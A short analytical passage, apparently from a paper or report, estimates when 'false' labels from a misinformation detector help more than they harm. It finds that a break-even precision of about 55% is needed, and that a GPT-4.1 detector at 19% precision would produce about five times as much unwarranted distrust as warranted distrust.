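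The good results also assume that the labels are right. If a platform's "false" labels had the same effect as the verdicts in the first experiment by He and colleagues, a correct label would lower trust in a false story by 0.78, and a mistaken one would lower trust in a true story by 0.96. If both changes mattered equally, the labels would do more good than harm only if their precision were above 0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.78), or about 55%. A detector with a precision of 19%, the figure calculated earlier for GPT-4.1's error rates at 10% prevalence, would cause about five times as much unwarranted distrust as warranted distrust.
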